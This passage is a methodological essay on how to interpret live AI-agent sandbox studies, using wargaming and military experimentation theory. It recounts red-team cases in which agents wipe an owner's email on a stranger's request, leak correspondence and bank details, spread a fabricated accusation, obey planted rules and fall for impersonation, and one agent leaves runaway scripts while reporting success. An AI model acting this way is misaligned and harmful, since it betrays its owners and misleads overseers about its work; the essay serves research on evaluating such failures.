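Rubel makes one exception to his rule that games are not experiments. In some wargames, players sit in separate cells that represent headquarters and exchange reports and orders over working communications equipment. The players really are commanding, even though the battles are simulated, so Rubel argues that analysts can treat data on the command process as experimental data, subject to the normal rules of scientific method. They must treat data on the simulated battles differently. He adds that a single run deserves less confidence than a series, and that researchers have obtained valid statistics from command experiments that ran simple games many times.

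This exception fits the live sandbox better than anything else in his article, because the agents are the real system and much of the society around them is staged. Researchers can therefore treat the agents' actions, such as which emails they sent, which requests they refused and which files they changed, as experimental data, but they have to treat the wider consequences as simulation. For example, Ash really did email a fabricated accusation to its contacts, but the quick replies from several participants are much weaker evidence of how such a rumour would spread among people who had never heard of the exercise.

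Rubel's example of a failed game shows that the exception is narrow. The Naval War College held a large Global War Game every year from 1979 to 2001, and in later years gave the players an advanced computer network. In the 2000 scenario, war was about to break out, and Blue had to act quickly in the first exchanges to avoid catastrophic casualties. The control group had a small cell of experts play the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the cell made fast, aggressive decisions that let Blue's commanders strike first and win a crushing victory. The official report enthusiastically endorsed networked speed of command.

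Rubel, who had watched the game, considered the verdict worthless. He argued that a real national leadership would not have decided like that, and that the commanders' speed helped only because permission came so quickly. This is one observer's judgement, and the official report took the opposite view, but his reasoning is persuasive. It also implies that the data on the command process were sound, because the officers in that game were really commanding. Those data could show how fast a networked staff acts once it has permission, but not that speed would win a war, because that conclusion also depended on the leadership's staged decision.

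The same division applies to every sandbox finding, and it matters more for agents than for officers. An officer has years of experience and may sense that the national leadership is behaving oddly. An agent has its training, but everything it knows about the particular situation comes from the text that the scaffold supplies, much of which the researchers wrote or arranged. Its behaviour is real but conditional on that text. The experiment shows that Jarvis disclosed the records to a stranger, given this owner, this mailbox and these permissions. Concluding that assistants leak their owners' records would add a claim about other people's mailboxes and permissions, which the researchers did not test.

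### Can a game test a hypothesis?

In *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (2017), written at the US Air War College, Murphy accepts most of Rubel's account but rejects its main restriction. He agrees that games are good at generating hypotheses and links this to abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from facts to the explanation that would best account for them. Perla places games in a "cycle of research" with exercises and mathematical analysis, so that a hypothesis from a game can be tested elsewhere. More controversially, Murphy claims that games can also provide some of the tests.

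Murphy answers two of Rubel's objections. The first is that games differ too much in design and purpose for anyone to compare their results. Murphy replies that this would also rule out comparative case studies, which social scientists rely on heavily. The second is that players do things in games that they would never do in reality, such as taking greater risks. Murphy replies that this would also discredit much of experimental psychology. He thinks critics have confused evidence with proof. An experiment in any science only adds weight for or against a claim, and the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended reporting how strong the evidence is and combining it with other evidence. Murphy calls it "hopelessly naïve" to exclude wargames from this process.

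Murphy is right that evidence can count without being proof, but he is less helpful on how much a particular game should count. Researchers who compare case studies choose cases for that purpose and state how they differ, and few wargames offer that. Rubel is also less absolute than Murphy suggests. He objects to comparing games that weren't designed for comparison, but he accepts repeated command experiments. Their disagreement is therefore largely about design, and several political scientists have responded by designing wargames as experiments.

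*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether losing a drone provokes a weaker response than losing an aircraft with a crew. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after an invented country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed drone, and the other three read that it had a crew of four, who had all died. The scenario was otherwise the same. There was no opposing team, so no umpire had to decide who came out ahead.

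None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three of the other teams did. Notes from the discussions helped explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, while a colonel on one of the other teams said "the gloves are off". The notes also showed that the drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected about looking weak if they did nothing.

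Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for statistical inference and treats them more like matched case studies. Random assignment still allows a rough calculation. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so the chance that those three would all be assigned to the crewed condition is 1 in 35, or about 3%. A single game, however realistic, could not support such a calculation. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 military officers using a similar scenario, and on average they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone.

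Lin-Greenberg cites earlier work by Jacquelyn Schneider, who built a comparison into a wargame by varying the conditions from one round to the next. He prefers to run parallel games close together in time, because events outside the game can otherwise change between conditions.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, solved the problem of small samples by moving the game online. In SIGNAL, three players run imaginary countries and compete for territory, resources and infrastructure over five rounds. Software applies the rules, so the game is rigidly assessed in Rubel's sense. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, these two had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they also had "tailored" weapons, with a low explosive yield or an electromagnetic effect. Reddie and Goldblum asked whether having the tailored weapons made nuclear use more likely,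 a question strategists had disputed since the 1950s without data.

In the game, having tailored nuclear weapons made almost no difference to whether players used nuclear weapons. The published regression coefficients imply that players used them in about 73% of games with or without the tailored ones. Some players may have used them in the last round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded that round, the figures were about 61% without tailored weapons and 66% with them, which was still not a statistically significant difference. They also surveyed 208 people using related scenarios and found a large effect. About 33% of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with about 64% of those who also had tailored ones.

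With 425 games, the 73% is a fairly precise estimate of behaviour in SIGNAL, but more games would not make it an estimate of how real governments behave. It obviously doesn't describe them, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A comparison between two versions of the game is more likely to apply elsewhere, because many of the game's peculiarities affect both versions alike. Even this is uncertain, because the same comparison gave different results in the game and the survey. Reddie (2024) has since remarked that researchers are only beginning to understand such laboratory effects. The limit on the 73% also applies to a failure rate measured in a sandbox, since more runs would make the rate more precise for that sandbox without showing how often agents fail elsewhere.

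*Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* (Rohrer, 2023) suggests a way to test a wargame against reality. Many people would play the same scenario alone, under the same rules, until an analyst had a distribution of outcomes. The analyst would then compare the distribution with a real battle, either past or future. Agreement would give some reason to trust the model as a whole, though it would not prove that every simplification was correct. The method is a proposal for classrooms and has not been shown to work, and a single battle supplies only one result to compare with the distribution.

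Other wargamers think the debate gives rigour too much importance. In *Is It a Wargame?*, Sepinsky (2021), writing as lead wargame designer at the US research organisation CNA, says that in his experience some of the most rigorous games had no lasting effect on their sponsors, while some hastily assembled ones changed how sponsors thought about their plans. He attributes this to what he calls the ecosystem around a game: the participants, the research before and after it, and the sponsor's willingness to keep working on the issues it raised. He argues that even Monopoly could teach people about real estate if a good facilitator discussed its flaws with them.

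Sepinsky gives a sound account of why some games are useful, but usefulness is different from truth. Downes-Martin and colleagues distinguish the two and consider a case that Sepinsky's standard handles badly, a game that looks valid but leads a competent decision-maker into a bad decision. They suggest this is the opposite of a valid and useful game. If Rubel is right about the 2000 Global War Game, its enthusiastic audience learned the wrong lesson. Sepinsky's argument works better as advice about what to do with an indicative result. The wiped email client, for example, is much more informative if somebody follows it up with a controlled test.

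### Adding up results from different games

A single wargame proves little, and combining findings from many can still mislead. Rubel describes a large military organisation that collected findings from wargames across the services and gave more weight to those that appeared more often. Most of these findings were comments by senior experts. Because the same experts attended one game after another, their favourite opinions recurred and were counted as independent confirmation.

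Better data would not have solved the problem. Rubel imagines two games in which several littoral combat ships, small warships for coastal waters, are sunk. The designers of the first game wanted to study the ship in coastal warfare and assessed its defences carefully. The second game was about command, and its umpires sank ships to see how headquarters would handle the reports. At least some of the second game's losses are therefore not evidence that the ship is vulnerable, though anyone who added up the losses from both games might treat them that way. Rubel admits that the example is a little contrived, and warns that the differences between real games are often subtler.

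The drained budgets on the Microsoft platform and at Edge Esmeralda are a close parallel. The Microsoft case is evidence about resistance to attack, while the Edge Esmeralda case is evidence about planning for demand. It would therefore be a mistake for a reviewer to record "resource exhaustion" in two of the four exercises and call it a common failure of agent networks. Counting privacy failures across the exercises would have the same problem, since only some of the exercises had attackers.

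Rubel wants analysts to combine the results of different games as partial views of one problem instead of counting them. One game may reveal a flaw in the arrangements for air support and another a shortage of the right weapons, and the analysis should include both even though neither confirms the other. Analysts can combine sandbox findings in the same way. Doug's warning to Mira left no entry in Mira's memory files, while agents on the Microsoft platform repeated warnings. Together, these findings suggest that agents can make one another more careful, provided the warning stays somewhere they will read it again. Neither team has tested this hypothesis.

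Murphy's defence of comparison does not really conflict with this. Two games can be evidence for the same claim if they measured the same thing under conditions that an analyst can describe. The person who combines them has to show that they did.

### Players who can start again

The arguments about wargames so far also apply to sandboxes with some adjustment, but the argument about repetition does not. Hanley distinguishes a game from a play of the game, as baseball is distinct from a particular match. A wargame can have many plays, but no play is an exact repeat, because returning players have learned from the last one and new players bring different habits. Perla likewise says in the working group's report that wargamers repeat games but do not replicate them.

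Software agents do not have this limitation. Researchers can save an agent's model version, instructions, memory files and mailbox, then start a hundred copies from the same moment, with no memory of one another. They could return Ash to the point just before Natalie Shapira asked it to delete her email, and give each copy the same request. If 30 of the 100 copies destroyed their email installation, the rate for that agent in that situation would probably lie between about 22% and 40%. The question would then belong in the stochastic row of Hanley's table instead of the structural one. Lin-Greenberg needed 28 busy professionals to obtain seven plays, whereas researchers rebuilding agent security incidents offline ran 70 agents after changing one line of configuration.

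The red-teamers, however, are as hard to reset as any wargame player. After the first reply, the hundred copies of Ash would give different answers, so Shapira would have to continue a hundred separate conversations, and she would get better with practice. Scripting her side would remove the persistence that produced the failure. Researchers can't rewind the outside world either, because agents that post on public websites or write to strangers change things that no saved copy contains.

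Copies of one agent also differ from a sample of players. Lin-Greenberg's participants came from several services and ranks, so when every team in a condition agreed, the agreement spanned different people. Running a hundred copies of Ash is like asking one player a hundred times, so it can establish a rate for Ash but not for agents in general, and *Agents of Chaos* used only two models. The copies might also agree only because they share a setup. Perla advises wargamers who keep getting the same result to check whether the game itself is producing it. Every copy of Ash, for instance, would start without a tool for deleting individual emails.

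## When can a result be blamed on the agents rather than on the exercise?

If every copy of Ash wiped its email because none had a tool for deleting a single message, the result would partly reflect how somebody had installed the software. Military researchers face the same difficulty when they test new equipment in the field. Richard Kass, who worked on US military tests and experiments for 25 years, set out a standard for such cases in a 2006 book, *The Logic of Warfighting Experiments*, and condensed it in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008).

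His standard has four requirements. GUIDEx, a manual from the defence science organisations of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also tells experimenters to meet four validity requirements, as one of its 14 principles. The Australian Defence Force's *Background for the Basic and Advanced Analytic Wargaming Courses* reproduces those principles, and the British *Defence Experimentation for Force Development Handbook* (2021) still refers its readers to GUIDEx.

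### Four requirements that compete

Kass explains the requirements with a two-day exercise. A unit looks for targets with its current sensors on the first day and with new sensors on the second, and the experimenters compare the percentage of targets it detects each day.

The new sensors must first work, and the unit's operators must know how to use them. Next, any change in detections has to stand out from ordinary variation. The experimenters must then isolate its cause, because the operators may have done better on the second day simply through practice. Finally, the result has to relate to real operations, so the exercise needs typical units, a realistic scenario and an enemy that reacts.

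No experiment can fully satisfy all four. Tight control and repeated trials make a change easier to detect and explain, but they remove the free play that makes an exercise resemble a real operation. The table shows how Kass rates four military methods, and the last row applies the same standard to an open live sandbox such as *Agents of Chaos*.

| Method | Is the capability used? | Is a change detected? | Is its cause isolated? | Does the result relate to real operations? |
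|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Easy, because a simulation can supply it | Yes, if the strategies differ greatly | Rarely, because two plays differ in too many ways | Fairly well, with real units and realistic scenarios |
| Computer simulation without players | Easy, for the same reason | Very well, over many runs | Very well, by changing one thing at a time | Doubtful, because the model rests on many assumptions |
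| Simulation with human operators | Easy, for the same reason | Less well, because people add variation | Between a simulation and a field trial | Better, because real staff make the decisions |
| Field experiment | Hardest, because it needs a working prototype | With difficulty, because trials are few | With difficulty | Best |
| Open live sandbox | Partly, because new scaffolds malfunction | Yes for a striking event, poorly for a difference in rates | Poorly | Well for the tools, less well for the people and the setup |

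The sandbox scores much like a field experiment. Its weakness in the second column matters only for some claims. We can see that Ash's email has stopped working without a control condition, but we need a comparison to claim that agents leak more under time pressure. Kass also warns that experimenters who run many statistical tests will find effects that aren't there. Twenty researchers trying whatever they like for two weeks will likewise produce many apparent patterns, and a reader who looks for one afterwards will probably find it.

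The military trade-off between precision and realism is milder for agents. In *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity*, a set of slides for a US test and evaluation group, Kass (2009) notes that repeating a trial increases precision but makes it less realistic, because the players become familiar with the scenario. Starting each trial from a saved copy of the agent prevents this for the agent, but its attackers still grow familiar with the scenario.

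### Did the agents get to act on their own?

Kass calls it almost a truism that the main lesson of most military experiments is that the new capability wasn't ready. *Agents of Chaos* had a similar result. It set out to study failures that arise when language models have autonomy, memory and tools, but while the memory and tools worked well enough to cause problems, the autonomy often didn't.

The agents' scheduled jobs were faulty until an upgrade on 10 February, about halfway through the exercise. Before then, most actions that looked autonomous had some human help. Someone would notice a failed job and restart it, or tell the agent to check its email. Ash also asked for detailed instructions even when people told it to act autonomously, so the faulty jobs don't fully explain the human help.

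The exercise is therefore much better evidence about agents that respond to people than about agents left alone. The agents had few working means of starting anything in the first week, so it is hardly reassuring if nobody saw one do something harmful unprompted. Kass lists a capability having no opportunity to perform among 21 threats to a valid experiment.

Human involvement does not invalidate the other findings. Jarvis disclosed bank details only because somebody asked for them, but the request was part of the situation the researchers wanted to study. The request would be a problem only if somebody cited the case as an example of an agent leaking data unprompted.

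The upgrade also divides the exercise in two. Shapira and colleagues date the wiped email client, the list of 124 emails and Jarvis's disclosures to 8 February or earlier, so these cases happened on the older software. None obviously depended on scheduled jobs, and they remain good evidence that such failures can occur. But if later attacks failed more often, nobody could tell whether the agents had become more careful, the attackers had run out of ideas, or the new software behaved differently.

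### Defects that pass for findings

Rubel uses the term "game artifacts" for defects in a simulation that corrupt its causes and effects. His simplest example is an umpire who looks up the result of an engagement in the wrong table. All the players' later decisions rest on that mistake, although their reasoning may be sound.

He refuses to excuse such defects as the fog of war. Designers can legitimately hide information from the players, for instance by showing them only what their reconnaissance could have seen. But if a faulty display puts an enemy unit in the wrong place, the organisers can't decide afterwards that the error represented deception or a broken radar, unless they designed the game to simulate that kind of failure.

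Researchers running a sandbox may be tempted to make the same excuse, since real deployments have bugs too. Rubel's rule has to be loosened somewhat here because the software is real. A bug that every OpenClaw user has is not an artefact, but a bug found only in one laboratory's installation is an artefact if the claim is about agents in general.

The list of 124 emails shows how hard this distinction can be to draw. The researcher who obtained the list had earlier sent Ash a message, which a system error had emptied. He complained on Discord, rejected the solutions Ash proposed and accused it of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. He then said that time was running out and asked for a table of all recent emails. Ash sent the table, and later sent the contents of nine messages unrelated to him.

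Ash disclosed its owner's correspondence to someone with no right to it, and the lost message doesn't change that. But the lost message makes it less clear that urgency caused the disclosure, because the researcher also had a real technical problem to complain about and an apology to exploit. The same deadline might not have worked for a stranger whose email had arrived normally.

The finding of an endless loop, which led an owner to shut down the agent Flux, was entirely an artefact, because a person had been keeping the conversation going. Shapira and colleagues then tried four ways to produce a loop on purpose.

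A non-owner asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The non-owner then asked it to record the time of each check in the file it was watching, so that each check would change the file. Ash handed the job to two background scripts, neither of which had a stopping condition, and announced that the setup was complete.

In the third attempt, Ash was asked to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code so the two could compare. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. In the last attempt, the non-owner told both agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and another question. They did so for about an hour, designing a protocol for coordinating agents, and then stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going.

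None of the deliberately started conversations went on forever. The hour-long exchange is a poor guide to how long such conversations might last, because it took place two days before the upgrade, when scheduled jobs were unreliable. The experiments did expose a different failure, in which Ash was asked to do a short task but left permanent processes running on its owner's machine and reported success. Without the follow-up, the exercise would have wrongly suggested that agents get trapped in conversation and missed their failure to clean up after a task.

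### Two models on two servers

The British handbook warns that experimenters who don't control what they vary can't identify the main driver of a change. *Agents of Chaos* has this problem when its two models are compared. Each model had a server to itself, Kimi on Chris's and Claude on Andy's, so the person in charge and the other agents nearby also differed.

Many of the most dramatic failures involved Kimi agents, including the wiped email client, the leaked bank details and the impersonator who took over Ash. These failures don't show that Claude is safer, because Chris's server, which hosted the Kimi agents, had twice as many agents to attack, and the researchers did not make the same requests on both servers. The Claude agents had lapses too. They carried out most of the file and command requests they received from a non-owner, and Doug gave away Andy's private email address while refusing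 to arrange a meeting with him.

Doug and Mira shared a model, an owner and a server, yet only Mira agreed to move a file for Natalie Shapira. If two agents so closely matched can respond differently to the same request, a single difference between Ash and Doug is very little evidence of how Kimi and Claude differ.

Researchers could separate the explanations by putting both models on both servers and repeating the same requests many times, but this would not remove every difference between the servers. Kass points out that groups can also differ in their members' skill, the conditions they face and how accurately observers record them. In a sandbox, one server's owner may notice more of what goes wrong than the other's.

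### When one trial changes the next

Comparing an agent with itself at different times avoids differences between groups, but the order of the trials could then explain the result. Kass gives the example of a crew that tests two equally good systems over four days and improves steadily with practice, scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 whichever system it uses. Which system appears better depends on the days on which the crew uses each one.

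| Order of testing | Total for the current system | Total for the future system |
|---|---|---|
| Current, current, future, future | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Current, future, current, future | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Current, future, future, current | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The last schedule gives the right answer only because the crew improves by the same amount each day. If the crew learned nothing until the fourth day and the scores were 1, 1, 1 and 4, the same schedule would give the current system 5 points and the future system 2. Sandboxes tend to change in jumps like this, such as when an upgrade arrives or an agent writes a line in its memory that affects everything it does afterwards.

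On Microsoft's internal platform, the change came from the agents. One agent wrote a privacy manifesto, and others echoed it as they refused attacks that had once worked. Microsoft Research traces the manifesto to a discussion that the attacks had set off, and reports that new agents adopted the more careful norms before they encountered the attacks.

Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one trial changes the outcome of another. It suggests that agents in a network can acquire a defence from attacks on other agents.

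The same process makes simple success rates misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds against 80% of agents before the manifesto and 20% afterwards. Researchers who make half their attempts in each period will report a success rate of 50%, which is wrong for both periods. If they test one attack in the first period and an equally effective one in the second, the first will look four times as effective.

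Collecting more attempts would not help much, because the usual margin of error assumes that attempts are independent, like coin tosses. When a single post changes the behaviour of many agents, a hundred later refusals may largely reflect that one event. Kass defines the experimental unit as the smallest unit that receives a treatment. If the treatment is a manifesto that everyone can read, the unit is the whole network, so Microsoft's single network gives a sample of one.

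For the same reason, the claim that the manifesto caused the refusals is still a hypothesis. Microsoft Research does not report how many agents refused before and after it appeared, and there was no second platform without it. The agents might have become more suspicious because the attacks were repetitive, or because one agent had been posting separate warnings about suspicious content. Researchers could test the manifesto's effect by copying the platform just before it appeared, keeping the post out of half the copies, and repeating the attacks in all of them.

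*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that individual agents adapted very little on Moltbook, a much larger, public social network for agents. Their writing drifted only modestly, they did not adjust to feedback, and direct interaction did not make them more alike. This doesn't contradict the Microsoft case, because agents could keep their own style and topics while copying a useful refusal. But it is a reason not to assume that a norm will spread just because thousands of agents can read it.

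Interference can also make later attacks easier. After a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt an outside document as its rules, everyone who later spoke to Ash was dealing with a compromised agent. In a sandbox that runs for weeks, some agents may learn to refuse while others carry an earlier attacker's instructions. An average over all of them could stay level despite both changes.

### Who was speaking on Moltbook?

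Moltbook shows how badly observers can misread agents' behaviour when nobody has the logs. It opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Within days, agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans, publishing manifestos against humanity and inventing a secret language. Many observers took this as emergent behaviour, which arises from agents' interactions without anyone planning it.

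Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argued that people were behind most of it. OpenClaw agents are woken by a timer called the heartbeat, and those on Moltbook were supposed to check the site every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their average length, and classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans.

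Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group and 54.8% into the human-influenced one, with the rest in between. Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous by this measure. Irregular accounts started the talk of consciousness, the crustacean religion and the cryptocurrency promotion.

The measure has a serious weakness, because software can also act at irregular intervals. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists some ordinary causes, such as another user mentioning the agent, the agent retrying a failed request, or the owner's laptop shutting down. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data and found that 99 kept irregular intervals. Half of the typical agent's actions came less than four minutes after the previous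 one, which suggests automation. That analysis included comments, which Li left out to exclude quick reactions, so it doesn't directly refute Li's figures, but it does show that irregular timing alone can't identify a human.

Other estimates for the same platform are far lower. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used signs such as long nightly gaps in activity and found that 8.8% of the agents in its sample might be under human control. Li's threshold gave 20.1% in that sample. Estimates of the share of human-influenced agents therefore range from 8.8% to 54.8%, and they depend heavily on the method and on which agents researchers include.

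Li's main check on the method used a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and forced every agent to log in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that agents run by humans came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to timer-driven agents resuming before the humans returned. Both figures may be right, since they cover different periods, but the two explanations conflict over which agents returned first. Li acknowledges having no posts whose true origin was known.

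The changes in theme after the restart are similarly ambiguous. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, which Li treats as evidence that people had been sustaining the theme. Use of the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, but Li attributes that to a disruption of Moltbook's own suggestions, because the site's instruction file had encouraged agents to share something they had helped their human with. Interest in either theme might also have faded without any change in who was posting.

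The instruction file is perhaps the most useful part of the case for people who run sandboxes. Thousands of agents used the same affectionate phrase, which appeared in a file they had all read. An observer who didn't know about the file could mistake the repetition for a shared culture, since no person needed to prompt any of the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) makes the broader point that the files owners write determine much of what Moltbook agents believe and post about. An agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule can therefore still be carrying out a human plan.

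*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that no analysis of public posts can fully establish whether an agent wrote a post by itself, because a private instruction from its owner could have produced the same text at the same time. Very fast reactions to an unexpected event are a partial exception, since a person would not have had time to write the instruction. The paper adds that access to the agents' configuration could resolve some of the uncertainty, and a sandbox's control group has that access.

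### What researchers can repair

The first fix is for the scaffold to label every turn with what triggered it, such as a heartbeat, a scheduled job, or a message from a person or another agent. Those labels could have immediately shown the owner who shut down Flux that somebody was keeping the conversation going. Microsoft Research recommends tracing messages across agents and logging where information came from, which would also help with attacks that pass through an intermediary.

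A trigger label records only what immediately set off an action. In the invented example of Ines's mailbox, the agent noted at a heartbeat that Tom helps with invoices. If it sends Tom a document at another heartbeat a week later, the log will record the action as unrequested, even though it began with Tom's story. Researchers therefore also need the history of the memory and instruction files, showing who or what prompted each line. Even with a complete record, they can establish that a deadline came before a disclosure, but not what the agent would have done without the deadline.

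Resetting the agents helps researchers tell whether the agents or the exercise caused a result, because they can repeat the same moment under different conditions. It also keeps one trial from affecting the next, since a restored agent carries nothing over. But resetting an agent to its first day would erase the weeks of memory that distinguish a live sandbox from an ordinary test, so researchers usually need a saved state from the middle of the exercise.

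Resetting individual agents would also hide the spread of a manifesto. Running parallel worlds, which are independent copies of the whole sandbox, keeps that spread observable because agents within each world can still warn or mislead one another. Researchers then compare worlds instead of individual agents. The worlds stay independent only if nothing passes between them, and a red-teamer who attacks three in turn will reuse whatever worked in the first. Parallel worlds also don't help with a defect they all share, such as a faulty scheduler.

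Kass recommends that experimenters planning a large exercise first run simulations to find the situations worth watching, then hold the exercise, then adjust the simulation to match what happened and use it to test what would have changed the result. Sandbox researchers can run that last test on the agents themselves. They could restore Ash to its state before it wiped its email and give half of the copies a tool for deleting one message. If only the copies without the tool destroyed their email setup, the missing tool would explain the scale of the damage. The copies that used the tool would still be at fault for deleting their owner's email on a stranger's instructions.

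## What do a successful attack and a failed attack each prove?

In one conversation, Ash wiped its owner's email setup on a stranger's instructions. This proves that an agent configured this way can do such a thing, but not how often it would, because the log would look the same whether Ash did it in half of such conversations or in one in a thousand. An existence claim, that a failure can happen, needs different evidence from a rate claim, that it happens a certain share of the time. *Agents of Chaos* makes only existence claims.

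### The argument from one counterexample

Shapira and colleagues argue that it takes extensive evidence to show that a system is robust, but "only a single concrete counterexample" to show that it is vulnerable. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To call an agent robust is to claim that no realistic approach will make it do serious harm.
2. One realistic approach that makes the agent do serious harm therefore refutes the claim.
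3. A researcher made such an approach, and the logs show what the agent did.
4. The agent therefore has a serious vulnerability under realistic conditions.

The reasoning is valid, and penetration testers rely on it routinely. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the facts. The logs usually make clear what the agent did, so the dispute will probably be about whether the approach was realistic and the harm serious.

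In one case, Natalie Shapira asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her. Without telling their owner, each created a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, and after the tenth the mail server stopped working. The case shows that a stranger could exhaust this owner's server through ordinary correspondence. But 100 megabytes would hardly strain a commercial mail service, so we can't tell from this case how serious the same behaviour would be elsewhere.

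Counterexamples are also a poor way to compare models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 models. All 13 would tie if one success were the test, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

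A counterexample is most useful when somebody was relying on the claim it refutes. Few security researchers still believe that agents can't be manipulated, so another example of manipulation adds little unless the method is new. For example, an owner may have assumed that an agent that recognises an impersonator in one channel will also recognise him in another. The attack on Ash refutes that assumption, and the owner can fix this weakness without knowing how often anyone would have exploited it.

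### What the failed attempts add

The attacks that Ash resisted are harder to interpret. The researcher who persuaded Ash to adopt an outside document as its rules later added "holidays" to the document, when Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher reminded Ash to follow the document, Ash refused about half the time. He then rewrote the instructions, sometimes using what Ash had said when it refused, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

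Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash's response depended on the wording of a request as well as the behaviour requested. They may be right, but repetition alone could have produced much the same record. If Ash had a 50% chance of complying with each request, whatever the wording, someone who asked five times would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher would also have had to repeat some of the refused requests unchanged.

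Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by opening a new private channel. If five had failed, a success rate of one in six would describe the danger poorly, because Ash had caught the impersonator by his account number in the shared channel but accepted his display name in the new one. The average would be too high for the shared channel and probably much too low for a new private one. Once the researchers knew this route, they could reuse it, as Shapira did when she had Ash spread the fabricated accusation.

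Failed attacks by one route are weak evidence that another route would fail too. Ash refused more than fourteen variants of disguised instructions, which is some of the best evidence of resistance in the study, but those variants did not test whether it would recognise its owner in a new channel. Shapira and colleagues warn that a failed attempt doesn't mean an attack can't work.

The team reports at least ten significant security breaches, but nobody can calculate a success rate from its cases because it did not record every failed attempt. Ten breaches in 50 attempts would be a success rate of 20%, while ten in 5,000 would be 0.2%. The published cases don't rule out either rate.

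Selective reporting doesn't weaken a claim that an attack can succeed, since Ash's email setup was lost regardless of how many refusals went unrecorded. But it would make almost any success rate calculated from the published cases too high, because researchers are more likely to write up an attack that worked. The published refusals were also selected, so we can't infer much from their number about how often the agents resisted.

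Attempts might be hard to count even with a complete log. Ash passed the test Shapira had planned, because it kept the password to itself, but then it wiped its email. Researchers looking for unexpected failures should follow such a turn. But if any bad outcome counts as a success for the attacker, a long conversation gives the attacker many more chances to succeed than a short one, so the two can't count as one attempt each.

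### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose an attack works with probability *p* each time somebody tries it, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5% and *k* is 20, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. After 100 attempts, it is over 99%. Twenty researchers who each tried such an attack once would probably find the failure, even though the agent resists 19 times out of 20. A determined team can therefore compile a long list of failures from an agent that rarely fails, and a careless team can miss them.

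The same formula shows that a short run of refusals proves little. If 14 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 19%. This upper limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)^14 = 0.05, where *p* is the success rate at which 14 straight failures would have a 5% chance. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

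The 19% applies to Ash only loosely, because it assumes independent attempts, and the fourteen that Ash refused were one researcher's variations on related ideas. If Ash recognised the first few as an attack, it would probably recognise the rest.

Independence is a strong assumption even in more orderly tests, and researchers can check it by comparing the formula's predictions with real runs. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Anthropic model against strong attacks hidden in material it reads. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report issued with the model, gives similar results for later models. The last column below shows the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

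| Model | Source | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

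Every observed figure is below the prediction, probably because a single-attempt rate averages over very different situations. If an attack works 10% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half, its average success rate is 5%. But the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds in a randomly chosen situation is only 44%, compared with the 64% calculated above, because repetition doesn't help in the resistant half.

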